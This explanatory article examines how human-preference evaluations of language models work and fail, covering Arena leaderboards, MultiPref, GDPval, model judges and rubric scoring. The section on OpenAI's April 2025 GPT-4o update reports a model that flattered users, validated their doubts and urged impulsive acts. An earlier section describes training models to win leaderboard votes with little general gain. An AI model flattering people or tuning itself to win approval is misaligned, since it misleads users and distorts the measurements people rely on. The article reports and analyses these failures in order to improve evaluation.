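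To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, keeping the amount of training the same and changing only the share of training data that came from Arena. They used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

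| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge stayed about the same or fell slightly. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses a model judge instead of human votes, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard. The models may also have become more useful for open-ended requests, which MMLU can't measure because it is a multiple-choice test. Still, the experiment shows that training for one kind of prompt can greatly change a model's apparent standing with little change in its general knowledge.

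Bansal and Maini say that developers were already doing this, and give Google's Gemma models as an example.

### Dishonest votes

Selecting or training a model to win votes works even when the votes are honest, but some may not be. Singh and colleagues did not investigate dishonest voting, but they cite several studies that found people could manipulate Arena's rankings at low cost. Near ties, like the one Huang and colleagues found at the top of the ranking, are clearly vulnerable to such manipulation.

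Arena's defences include software that detects bots and suspicious voting patterns, a limit on votes from each network address, and the removal of duplicate prompts. Outsiders can't easily judge how well these work, because Arena cleans the data before releasing it.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

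OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

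The company made this assessment early and gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. But the explanation is plausible and fits the controlled experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training a model for approval led people to accept more wrong answers.

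A thumbs-up differs from a pairwise preference because the user sees only one answer and chooses whether to rate it. Users who do rate may be unusually pleased or annoyed. With nothing to compare it to, someone who asks for an opinion on a weak business plan may also be happy with praise until they see a more candid answer beside it.

Pairwise votes might have favored sycophantic answers too. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, in which different users get different versions. Such tests record thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, how people use the model, and their choices between answers shown side by side. OpenAI says the overall results looked good, but doesn't give separate results for the side-by-side choices. Arena voters' preference for very positive answers also suggests that pairwise votes might favor sycophancy, although a cheerful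 answer isn't necessarily sycophantic.

Both kinds of feedback have a timing problem, because a user who clicks a button straight after reading an answer doesn't yet know whether the advice will work out. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### Many users against a few testers

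OpenAI's only warning before the launch came from experienced testers on its staff who spend time talking to each new model. Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off, but none formally flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. The offline tests, which run on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the tests in the launch process measured sycophancy.

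OpenAI therefore had to weigh positive numbers against a vague feeling among a few experts. It launched the update because the results with users were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's choice is easy to understand because results from many users contain less noise than the impressions of a few testers, and the testers had no stated criteria that a colleague could check. But even a test on all of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users would not have corrected for users' shared tendency to reward agreement.

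A vague worry from testers seems most useful as a reason to delay a launch until someone has identified and measured the problem. This doesn't mean OpenAI should always side with its testers. They may have had similar doubts about other updates that turned out to be fine, and the company doesn't say how often that happens.

OpenAI's changes went partly in this direction. It said it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process
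- treat problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the user numbers look good
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations

The sycophancy tests are probably the most important of these for evaluation. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so a grader can check an answer against a stated standard, whether or not the user liked it.

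## MultiPref: the same answers judged by crowd workers and experts

Arena's founders had experts judge only a few hundred battles, most of which had an obvious favourite. MultiPref, a dataset that Lester James Miranda and colleagues released in 2024, allows a much larger comparison. Two crowd workers and two experts judged each of its 10,461 pairs of answers.

### Who the experts were

The answers came from GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and two sizes of Tulu 2, an open model. According to Bakshi and colleagues, each of the 21 possible pairings appears about 500 times. Six of those pairings compare a model with itself, so more than a quarter of the comparisons can't affect how the models rank.

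According to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), the annotators gave an overall preference and also judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The five-point scale ran from a clear preference for one answer to a clear preference for the other, with a tie in the middle.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that MultiPref recruited its annotators through Prolific and classified them as experts based on their education, such as whether they had a bachelor's or graduate degree. Because both groups came from the same website and did the same task, they were probably more alike than the crowd workers and professional translators in Freitag's study. The experts' votes are preferences, so they count as expert labels and not gold-standard ones.

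### Opposite winners, identical rankings

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, August 2026) compared the crowd workers' judgments with the experts'. One difficulty was that a pool of two has no majority when its members disagree, and the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. Annotators within a group clearly do vary, although Miranda and colleagues had assumed that they do not.

Jha's main analysis therefore uses only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers also agreed with each other. Jha did the same with MT-Bench, where the benchmark's authors and the recruited experts had judged some of the same answers.

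| | MultiPref | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Pools | Experts and crowd workers | Recruited experts and the authors |
| Comparisons with both pools unanimous | 2,885 | 246 |
| Pools gave different verdicts | 23.6% | 30.5% |
| Pools named opposite winners | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| Models that changed rank | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

"Different verdicts" includes cases where one pool called a tie and the other picked a winner. The MT-Bench figure of 8.5% represents only about 21 comparisons. Still, the two MT-Bench pools, neither made up of crowd workers, named opposite winners about as often as MultiPref's experts and crowd workers did. This is a first hint that expertise may not be the main cause of the disagreement.

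To use all 10,461 pairs, an evaluator needs a rule for split votes. Suppose one expert prefers A, the other prefers B, and both crowd workers prefer B. The experts and crowd workers have chosen opposite winners if the rule counts a split as a win for A, but not if it counts a split as a tie.

| Rule for a split pool | Different verdicts | Opposite winners | Models that changed rank |
|---|---|---|---|
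| Choose A, then B, then tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Choose B, then tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Choose A, then tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |
| Always call a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |

Jha used the first rule for the rankings. The third rule is the only one that changes the order, and Jha attributes this to an imbalance in the data, in which B wins 1.78 times as often as A. (The pairings of a model with itself could show whether annotators simply favoured the second position, but Jha doesn't report them separately.)

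The 2.5% in the last row and the 9.2% from the unanimous subset come from the same disagreements. If every split counts as a tie, the two pools can pick opposite winners only when both are unanimous. This happened on about 265 pairs, which is 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs in the unanimous subset and 2.5% of all 10,461 pairs. Jha calls 9.2% a floor because the subset leaves out harder items, but it is also fair to say that experts and crowd workers unanimously contradicted each other on one in forty of all pairs.

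### How the disagreements cancel

Like voters' errors, disagreements between crowd workers and experts change a ranking only if they favour some models over others. Suppose both groups judge the same 1,000 comparisons involving one model and pick opposite winners in 92 of them. If the crowd workers pick the model in 50 of those and the experts pick it in the other 42, the model gets eight more wins from the crowd workers, and its win rate is 0.8 percentage points higher. If the crowd workers picked it in all 92, its win rate would be 9.2 points higher.

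In MultiPref, most of the disagreements between crowd workers and experts cancelled out. Switching from experts to crowd workers changed the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighbours on the leaderboard swap places only if the lower one gains enough on the higher one to close the gap. Jha puts the standard deviation of that relative change at 2.6 points. If such changes follow a bell curve, each gap has the following chance of closing. The 38% is Jha's figure, and the other chances come from the same calculation.

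| Neighbours | Gap between win rates | Chance of swapping |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 11.1 points | almost 0% |
| 2nd and 3rd | 2.9 points | 13% |
| 3rd and 4th | 2.8 points | 14% |
| 4th and 5th | 0.8 points | 38% |
| 5th and 6th | 2.5 points | 17% |

The rankings were identical partly by luck, since fourth and fifth place could easily have swapped. The match also depends partly on the choice of models, because a wider range of quality leaves larger gaps between them.

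### Ten models, or twenty

Arena ranks far more than six models, so the gaps between them are smaller. Jha estimated the chance that switching pools would displace at least one model on a larger leaderboard.

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one moves |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 0.9997 |

These figures closely match the formula

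$$P = 1 - \left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{2.6}\right)\right]^{K-1}, \qquad g = \frac{20.1}{K-1},$$

where *K* is the number of models, *g* is the gap between neighbours in percentage points, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations. The expression in square brackets is the chance that one pair of neighbours keeps its order, and the leaderboard stays the same only if all *K* − 1 pairs do.

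The estimate assumes that:

- the models are evenly spaced over the same 20-point range as the original six
- switching pools shifts win rates by as much on a large leaderboard as on this small one
- the shifts follow a bell curve and are independent from one model to the next

Jha argues that models on real leaderboards are closer together, which would make swaps more likely. But a leaderboard with more models may also cover a wider range of quality. Independence is also doubtful, because if crowd workers like long answers more than experts do, all the long-winded models will rise together and keep their order among themselves.

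Jha trusts the extrapolation mainly because resampling the real six-model data also gave 28%, but that agreement looks like a coincidence. The formula gives 28% only for evenly spaced models. With the real, uneven gaps it gives roughly 60%, and it can't give less than the 38% for fourth and fifth place alone.

The general conclusion still holds, because with twenty models almost any plausible shift will make some neighbours swap. But "at least one model moves" is an easy standard to meet. Under the same assumptions, switching pools would reverse the order of about 13 of the 190 pairs of models. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, would be about 0.86. Most of the reversed pairs would be close neighbours, whose order readers shouldn't trust anyway.

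Researchers who evaluate search engines have found much the same. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) showed that rankings of search systems barely changed when different people judged which documents were relevant, even though they disagreed substantially. For *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025), Parry, Fröbe and colleagues had eight academics rejudge a popular 2019 test set. Agreement on single documents was low, but tau between the old and new rankings was 0.88 to 0.90. Some systems fell noticeably under the new judgements, especially some that used large language models or had learned from them.

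Small shifts in rankings can still be biased. In *Relevance assessment*, Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008) compared judgments by the experts who had written the search topics, other experts, and non-experts. Switching judges changed the rankings slightly but consistently, and the researchers concluded that non-experts may not be able to replace experts.

### Would two groups of experts disagree as often?

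Jha's title suggests that the answer depends on whose labels count as gold. Showing this requires that crowd workers and experts disagree more often than two samples from a single pool would. Jha doesn't report how often two such samples would pick opposite winners, but a simple calculation suggests they could do so nearly as often as the crowd workers and experts did.

Suppose there is only one population of judges, and the "experts" and "crowd workers" are two random pairs from it. Suppose also that on half the comparisons, people are evenly divided between A, B and a tie, while on the other half, 80% prefer one answer, 10% the other and 10% call a tie. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of people who choose each answer on a given comparison, the chance that one pair both choose A and the other pair both choose B is $2p_A^2p_B^2$.

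| | Invented single population | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges from one pool disagree | 50.3% | 50.1% (experts) |
| Both pairs are unanimous | 27.3% | 27.6% |
| Unanimous pairs give different verdicts | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Unanimous pairs name opposite winners | 6.9% | 9.2% |

The invented population comes close to the real figures even though its pools don't differ. If ties are rarer on the evenly divided half (40% for A, 40% for B and 20% ties), the last figure rises to 11%, above the real one. So we can't conclude from the 9.2% that the real pools differ, though they may.

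The shifts in win rate are slightly better evidence of a difference. Each model was compared with the other five about 2,500 times. With as many disagreements as Jha's first rule produces, chance alone would typically shift a model's win rate by about 1.2 points, and the measured shift was 1.9. There may well be a real difference between the pools, but six models are too few to be sure. If the real shift is about 1.5 points, the chance of displacement falls to about 75% with ten models and stays above 99% with twenty.

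MultiPref keeps each person's votes, so it could settle part of the question. An evaluator could compare how often an expert disagrees with another expert, a crowd worker with another crowd worker, and an expert with a crowd worker. If the pools are alike, the three rates should be about equal. The evaluator could also rank the models separately with each expert's votes to see how much the ranking changes within one pool. But the data can't show how often two pairs of experts would contradict each other, because only two experts judged each answer pair.

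Researchers have made this kind of comparison in other tasks. Parry and colleagues found a kappa of 0.34 to 0.47 between two of their new assessors, and 0.28 to 0.31 when they included the original one. Changing assessors mattered for those searches, but agreement within the new group was already low. The contrast was sharper in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025). In 48% of cases where the experts' median verdict was that a reply was dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought it validated emotions or showed understanding, whereas no two experts ever disagreed in that way.

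MultiPref's disagreements seem to come mostly from taste and unclear prompts. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in about 39% of its pairs. In a sample of these, length contributed to 38% of the disagreements and errors to only 14%. For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators had to choose between answers of 356 and 53 words. Such disagreements mostly cancel out in a ranking if experts and crowd workers have the same mix of tastes, but not if one group prefers longer answers on average.

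### Which humans a model judge agrees with

Disagreements matter when labels are used individually, for example to check a model judge, even if they cancel out in a ranking. Jha had three open models judge a sample of 2,500 MultiPref pairs, with the answers shown in both orders, and compared their verdicts with each pool's. The first three columns of figures cover only the pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

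| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Crowd's lead | Crowd's lead, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points | 2.6 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points | 2.2 points |

All three judges agreed more with the crowd workers than with the experts, by about 4 to 7 points. The last column deserves more weight because Jha chose that measure in advance as the main one. The lead there is only 2 to 4 points, and for two of the three judges it could be due to chance.

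It isn't clear why the judges would agree more with the crowd workers than with the experts. Jha suggests that developers may have trained the judges on crowd workers' preferences, but couldn't test this. A difference in how often the two pools called ties could also explain it, because a judge that rarely calls a tie will agree more often with people who rarely do. Jha doesn't report the pools' tie rates.

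Results from other studies vary. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), a model judge agreed with lay users 80% of the time on questions about diet and mental health, more often than it agreed with experts in those subjects. But the study of empathic communication includes examples where experts and language models agree and crowd workers differ from both.

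A claim that a judge "agrees with humans" therefore needs to specify which humans. The first Qwen model's agreement rate could be 47% or 54%, depending on the pool of annotators. Either number means little without knowing how often annotators in that pool agree with each other, and MultiPref's experts did so only half the time.

The claim should also describe how the judge gave its verdicts. When Jha changed only the output format, from a small structured record to a single digit, the judge gave the same verdict on 47.2% of 500 pairs. This change affected verdicts much more than switching between experts and crowd workers did.

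An average agreement rate also doesn't show how a judge behaves when people are divided. Zhang and colleagues found that a model judge named a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which people's preferences diverged, and in 73.1% of those on which people agreed. Evaluators can detect this pattern only if they keep the individual votes, which are also useful for training. In *ResponseRank* (2025), a reward model that learned how strongly the four annotators agreed on each pair scored 3 points higher on the reward-model benchmark RewardBench 2 than one that learned only which answer they preferred.

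## GDPval: when experts' preferences are the reference

MultiPref's experts were people with degrees who judged chatbot answers on many subjects. For GDPval, OpenAI had professionals judge work from their own occupation, so nurses compared care plans and lawyers compared legal briefs. These professionals were far better qualified than most voters but still often disagreed about which piece of work was better.

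### From a task to a verdict

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience turned their own work into tasks. Each task includes a request, often some reference files, and a deliverable, which is the finished work the professional produced. In one task, shown on Patwardhan and colleagues' 2026 conference poster, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write an illustrated PDF guide to managing reservations. Other people reviewed each task at least three times before it entered the set.

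The full set has 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI has published 220 of them, five per occupation. OpenAI calls these the "gold subset", but the experts' verdicts on these tasks are overall preferences, so they are expert labels rather than gold-standard labels.

The 220 tasks took professionals nearly seven hours each on average. Another expert in the same occupation then saw the request and files, ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables and explained the ranking in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year of full-time work for one person.

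The experts didn't know which deliverable came from a model, but they may sometimes have guessed. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. If experts tend to mark down work they recognise as AI-generated, the win rates are biased against the models.

### What a win or tie means

Experts judge the model's work to be better than the professional's, as good, or worse. OpenAI's headline figure is the share of wins and ties together, so a tie counts fully in the model's favour, whereas Arena counts it as half a win. This makes 50% a lenient standard for matching a professional. If two equally good workers tie in a share *t* of comparisons, each will score

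$$\text{wins or ties} = \frac{1-t}{2} + t = \frac{1+t}{2} .$$

With 20% ties, that comes to 60%.

A win also shows only that an expert preferred the model's work to one professional's attempt, not that the work was fit to use. The win rate counts every loss equally, however bad the work was. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the severity of GPT-5's losses. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", for work that might insult a customer or give a wrong diagnosis, and about 26% were "bad". The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". In 23% of ratings, the second expert thought that GPT-5's work was better than the professional's.

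The requests are also unusually complete. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval to correlate with real usefulness but warn that such self-contained tasks can't show that a model could do a whole job.

### Why experts preferred one deliverable

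Because experts explain their rankings, GDPval offers something that a plain vote does not. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the explanations for four models' losses into categories:

- **Instructions.** This was the most common reason for Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to lose. Gemini and Grok often promised a file and didn't supply it, or ignored the reference data.
- **Presentation.** GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude was especially good at layout and slide design.
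- **Accuracy.** GPT-5 and Grok made the fewest errors of this kind, though all four models sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

These counts show that the overall verdict combines very different qualities. Claude ranked first overall, although GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating. Each loss got at most one category, so the counts can't show how often a deliverable was both ugly and wrong.

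The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that PDFs, spreadsheets and other non-text formats make up over 80% of the deliverables, which helps explain Claude's high score. On plain text, Claude was far behind the professionals. Appearance may not explain the whole difference, because plain text and slides come from different occupations.

A small experiment shows that presentation matters. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its files into images and check them before submitting. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, serious formatting errors in its slides fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The instructions also asked for accuracy checks and less padding, so better formatting may not account for the whole gain.

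### Results in 2026

| Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, best in the 2025 paper | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

The last four figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026). If they cover the 220 published tasks, GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 is about four tasks, which could easily be noise. The rise since 2025 is far too large to be due to chance.

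When models beat or match the professional this often, the professional's work becomes less useful for telling them apart. Patwardhan and colleagues had suggested that strong models could eventually replace the human baseline. GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranks models with Elo-style scores. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported second-edition scores of 1,760 for Claude Fable 5, 1,748 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,494 for GPT-5.5. The 12-point gap between the top two corresponds to a win rate of under 52% for the leader.

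GDPval-AA uses model judges. Its second version replaced a single judge with a rotating panel of three and raised the limit from 100 to 250 turns per task, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. By September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) was citing version 2.1. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). A GDPval-AA score therefore can't continue the series in the table. It compares models with each other, and it depends on how well model judges stand in for the experts.

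### What 71% agreement can show

Patwardhan and colleagues tested that kind of substitution with an automated grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Neither figure is a plain share of identical verdicts. Each verdict counts as 1 for the model, 0 for the professional and 0.5 for a tie, and the agreement between two verdicts is

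$$1 - |H_1 - H_2| .$$

If one expert calls a tie and the other picks a winner, their verdicts count as half an agreement. People who chose at random among the three verdicts would score 56%. The experts scored about 15 points above chance and the grader about 10, so the grader's deficit is larger than it appears from the headline figures.

In a simple model, every comparison has a right answer, nobody calls a tie, and each expert independently finds the right answer with probability *p*. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

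$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2 .$$

An agreement rate of 71% then implies that each expert is right about 82% of the time. A perfect judge would therefore match any one expert on only about 82% of comparisons. Agreement with a single expert can't show which of the two is wrong when they differ, so an evaluator who trusted that expert completely would count the other 18% as the judge's mistakes.

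Under the same model, as on MT-Bench, a good judge can agree with an expert more often than another expert does, so its agreement rate can exceed 71%. A panel can also be right far more often than any of its members.

| Experts on the panel | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 3 | 92% |
| 5 | 96% |
| 9 | 99% |

These gains require the experts to make different mistakes. The model also assumes that there is a right answer, which is less plausible for some kinds of work than for others.

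### Judging research proposals

Research proposals are an extreme case, because nobody can look up whether an untested idea is good. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 105 computer science researchers compare proposals from 24 AI systems. All the systems worked from the same titles and abstracts, and each researcher judged topics within their own field. The researchers cast over 6,000 votes on overall quality and on four narrower questions.

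| Question | Agreement between researchers | Agreement of 14 model judges with researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 56.8% | 59.5–72.6% |
| Novelty | 54.4% | 60.0–68.5% |
| Feasibility | 53.8% | 54.9–64.6% |
| Significance | 56.5% | 56.3–65.7% |
| Specificity | 55.9% | 58.8–69.3% |

The two columns can't be measuring quite the same thing, so the model judges' higher agreement with researchers doesn't show that any model outdid the experts. If researchers agree with each other 56.8% of the time, even the best possible judge could match a single researcher only about 68% of the time, yet Gemini 3 Pro reached 72.6%. The columns must differ in how they count ties or in which votes they use.

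Chen, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model judges did worst on feasibility because they have trouble spotting weak methods in plausible ideas. That may be true, but the researchers also agreed with each other least about feasibility, which limits how closely any judge could match them.

The ranking was much steadier than the individual votes. In 200 trials with a random half of the researchers, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.98 with the full one. But adjusting for the length of the proposals changed the rankings much more, giving correlations of 0.75 to 0.88. Much of the researchers' disagreement therefore averaged out, while any length bias they shared would not. (Longer proposals may also have been better, since they often contained more of the method.)

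Asking about a particular quality didn't make the researchers agree more. The systems' scores on the five questions were also almost interchangeable, with correlations above 0.95. The best systems may have been better at everything, or the researchers may have formed one overall impression and used it to answer every question, as Hosking's crowd workers seemed to do.

### Checking facts in finished work

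Experts agree almost perfectly when the question is narrow enough. In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 200 professional tasks that involve reading materials such as blueprints, maps and medical images. For each task, an expert wrote a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail criteria weighted from 1 to 5. The average rubric has 71 criteria, and a typical criterion gives the value the deliverable should contain or the error it may have.

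Three experts checked one deliverable for each of 50 tasks. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 99.8% of criteria, compared with about 58% expected by chance. A model judge agreed with them on 96.2%. When it differed from the experts' majority, it was more often too lenient, passing 7.1% of the criteria they had failed and failing 2.1% of those they had passed.

*MKA* says near-unanimity is expected for objective checks. The study covered only criteria with weights of 3 to 5 and left out some redundant checks that the deliverables had passed. Agreement might be lower on minor formatting points.

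A rubric doesn't guarantee this level of agreement. The translators who marked errors under a detailed scheme disagreed a lot, but they had to find the errors themselves. In *MKA*, the rubric's author had already worked out the correct values, so the raters only had to check for them.

Most of the gap between 57% and 99.8% therefore probably comes from the difference in what the experts were asked, though this isn't certain because the two studies also used different experts and different work. A better test would have the same experts judge the same deliverables both ways, first by choosing the better one and then by checking each against a rubric. GDPval would suit this test well because its task writers also produced rubrics, according to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025).

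### What a rubric settles in advance

A rubric doesn't remove every difference of opinion. Some of it moves to the person who chooses the criteria and weights. In *MKA*, a deliverable's score is the weighted share of criteria that it meets:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j} ,$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion *j* and $s_j$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Two accountants could agree on every pass and fail but still disagree about which report is better, as in this invented example.

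| Criterion | Report A | Report B | First accountant's weight | Second accountant's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The total is correct | Pass | Fail | 5 | 3 |
| Every requested section is there | Fail | Pass | 2 | 3 |
| The charts are readable | Fail | Pass | 2 | 2 |

Report A wins 56% to 44% with the first accountant's weights and loses 38% to 63% with the second's. A 100% agreement rate on the criteria doesn't show whose weights are better. The weights are at least written in the rubric, so a third accountant can object to them.

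Rubrics can also miss things that experts notice. *MKA* used GDPval's published rubrics to grade Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 88.1% with its tool for viewing images and 88.2% without it. GPT-5, in contrast, won more comparisons after it was told to look at the pages it had produced. Gemini 4 Carbon, the newer model, may make fewer formatting mistakes. But an expert will dislike a PDF full of black squares even if the rubric doesn't mention them.

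Overall comparisons can separate models that a rubric scores almost equally. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, had a model judge assess hypotheses from 15 models, using both a rubric and comparisons. The models' rubric scores fell within one point of each other on a scale from 1 to 5, while their ratings from comparisons spanned about 365 points. The wider spread is useful only if it reflects quality, because comparisons will also magnify a small but consistent difference in style.

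For work with checkable facts, it seems best to score the facts with a rubric and have experts compare the rest separately. A good layout then can't hide a wrong total, and experts can still reward work that is clearer or more useful in ways nobody listed beforehand.

### Mistakes or different priorities

The remaining disagreement can be treated as error. Experts get tired, skip a file or miss a wrong number, and a majority vote removes many of these lapses. The 23% of GPT-5's losses that a second expert would have reversed are much less troubling if they mostly came from such lapses.

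The other view is that experts want different things. If 60 out of 100 accountants prefer a detailed workbook and 40 prefer a short one, the majority label is "detailed". That label correctly predicts what most accountants would choose, but it is wrong for the other 40, and collecting more votes would not change that.

Code offers a good example because a program can work and still divide opinion. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, collected 2,944 pairs of Python solutions that differed in their comments, structure, readability or efficiency. Three of 73 experts judged each pair. For a short program that generates Fibonacci numbers, one expert strongly preferred the version with extensive comments, and the other two preferred the one with few. It is hard to call either choice a mistake. A separate group of 25 engineers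 said that such choices depend on the project and the company's requirements. (Efficiency is less a matter of taste, since a faster program is usually better if everything else is equal.)

Lin and colleagues make a similar argument about business proposals. They tried to get a small language model to reproduce the exact scores of nine experts. Without any examples, it matched one expert 34% of the time and another only 2%. Adding each expert's stated criteria made one version of the model less accurate for seven of the nine. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words, and that a single stable standard may not exist.

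This is weaker evidence than the code study. Low accuracy shows that an expert's scores differ from the model's guesses, which could just mean that the expert uses the scale differently. The experts also wrote down their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have misremembered their reasons. And a small model may be bad at applying even good written criteria.

### How to tell them apart

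An agreement rate doesn't show whether experts disagree because they make mistakes or because they have different priorities. The 71% in GDPval could mean that every expert is right 82% of the time, or that experts all agree on 42% of comparisons and split evenly on the other 58%. In the second case, there would be no majority preference to find on those 58%, so a panel of nine would do no better there than a panel of three.

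Three experts per deliverable, as in GDPval, are too few to tell which case is true, because if nobody calls a tie, all three would agree on about 56% of comparisons in both cases. With five experts, the patterns of agreement would differ between the two cases.

| Votes of five experts | Each is right 82% of the time | Unanimous on 42%, evenly split on 58% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 38% | 46% |
| 4 to 1 | 41% | 18% |
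| 3 to 2 | 21% | 36% |

Many 3-to-2 votes would suggest that extra graders won't help much, though such splits could still come from careless guessing between two similar deliverables. To check, evaluators can show the same experts the same pair again a few weeks later. The disagreement is mostly noise if the experts contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, and it reflects stable differences if they repeat their verdicts.

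Stable differences between experts should also appear when they judge new work. Each of Mokhova's experts judged roughly 90 or 180 pairs, about a quarter of which would be about comments if the pairs were spread evenly. If the experts who prefer heavy commenting in half of their comment pairs also prefer it in the other half, they have a consistent taste that a single label would leave out.

An expert who consistently disagrees with her colleagues may still be mistaken, since she may overlook the same kind of error every time. Evaluators can check by pointing out the error and asking her to vote again. If an accountant changes her vote when she learns that the total is wrong, her first vote was a mistake. If she already knew about the error and still prefers the clearer report, her priorities differ from her colleagues'.

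## Correcting many cheap votes with a few expert labels

An expert needs over an hour to judge one pair of GDPval deliverables, while Arena's visitors vote for free. Most evaluators will therefore have many cheap votes and few expert labels. They can adjust the votes for length and formatting without experts, but this can't separate bias from quality. With a few hundred expert labels, they can at least estimate how far the cheap votes are from the experts' verdicts on average.

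### Measuring the gap

The main method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). They designed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many guesses by a machine-learning system, but it works equally well with crowd votes in place of the guesses:

1. Collect crowd votes on a large sample of items.
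2. Draw a smaller random sample and have both the crowd and experts judge it.
3. On the smaller sample, subtract the crowd's win rate from the experts' win rate.
4. Add that difference to the crowd's win rate on the large sample.

Let $f$ be 1 if the crowd prefers model A's answer and 0 if it prefers model B's, and let $Y$ be the expert's verdict on the same scale. With $N$ items that only the crowd judged and $n$ that both judged, the estimate of the experts' win rate is

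$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i) .$$

The corrected estimate is right on average, whatever biases the crowd has, because the expected gap between crowd votes and expert labels is the same in a random sample as in the full set of items.

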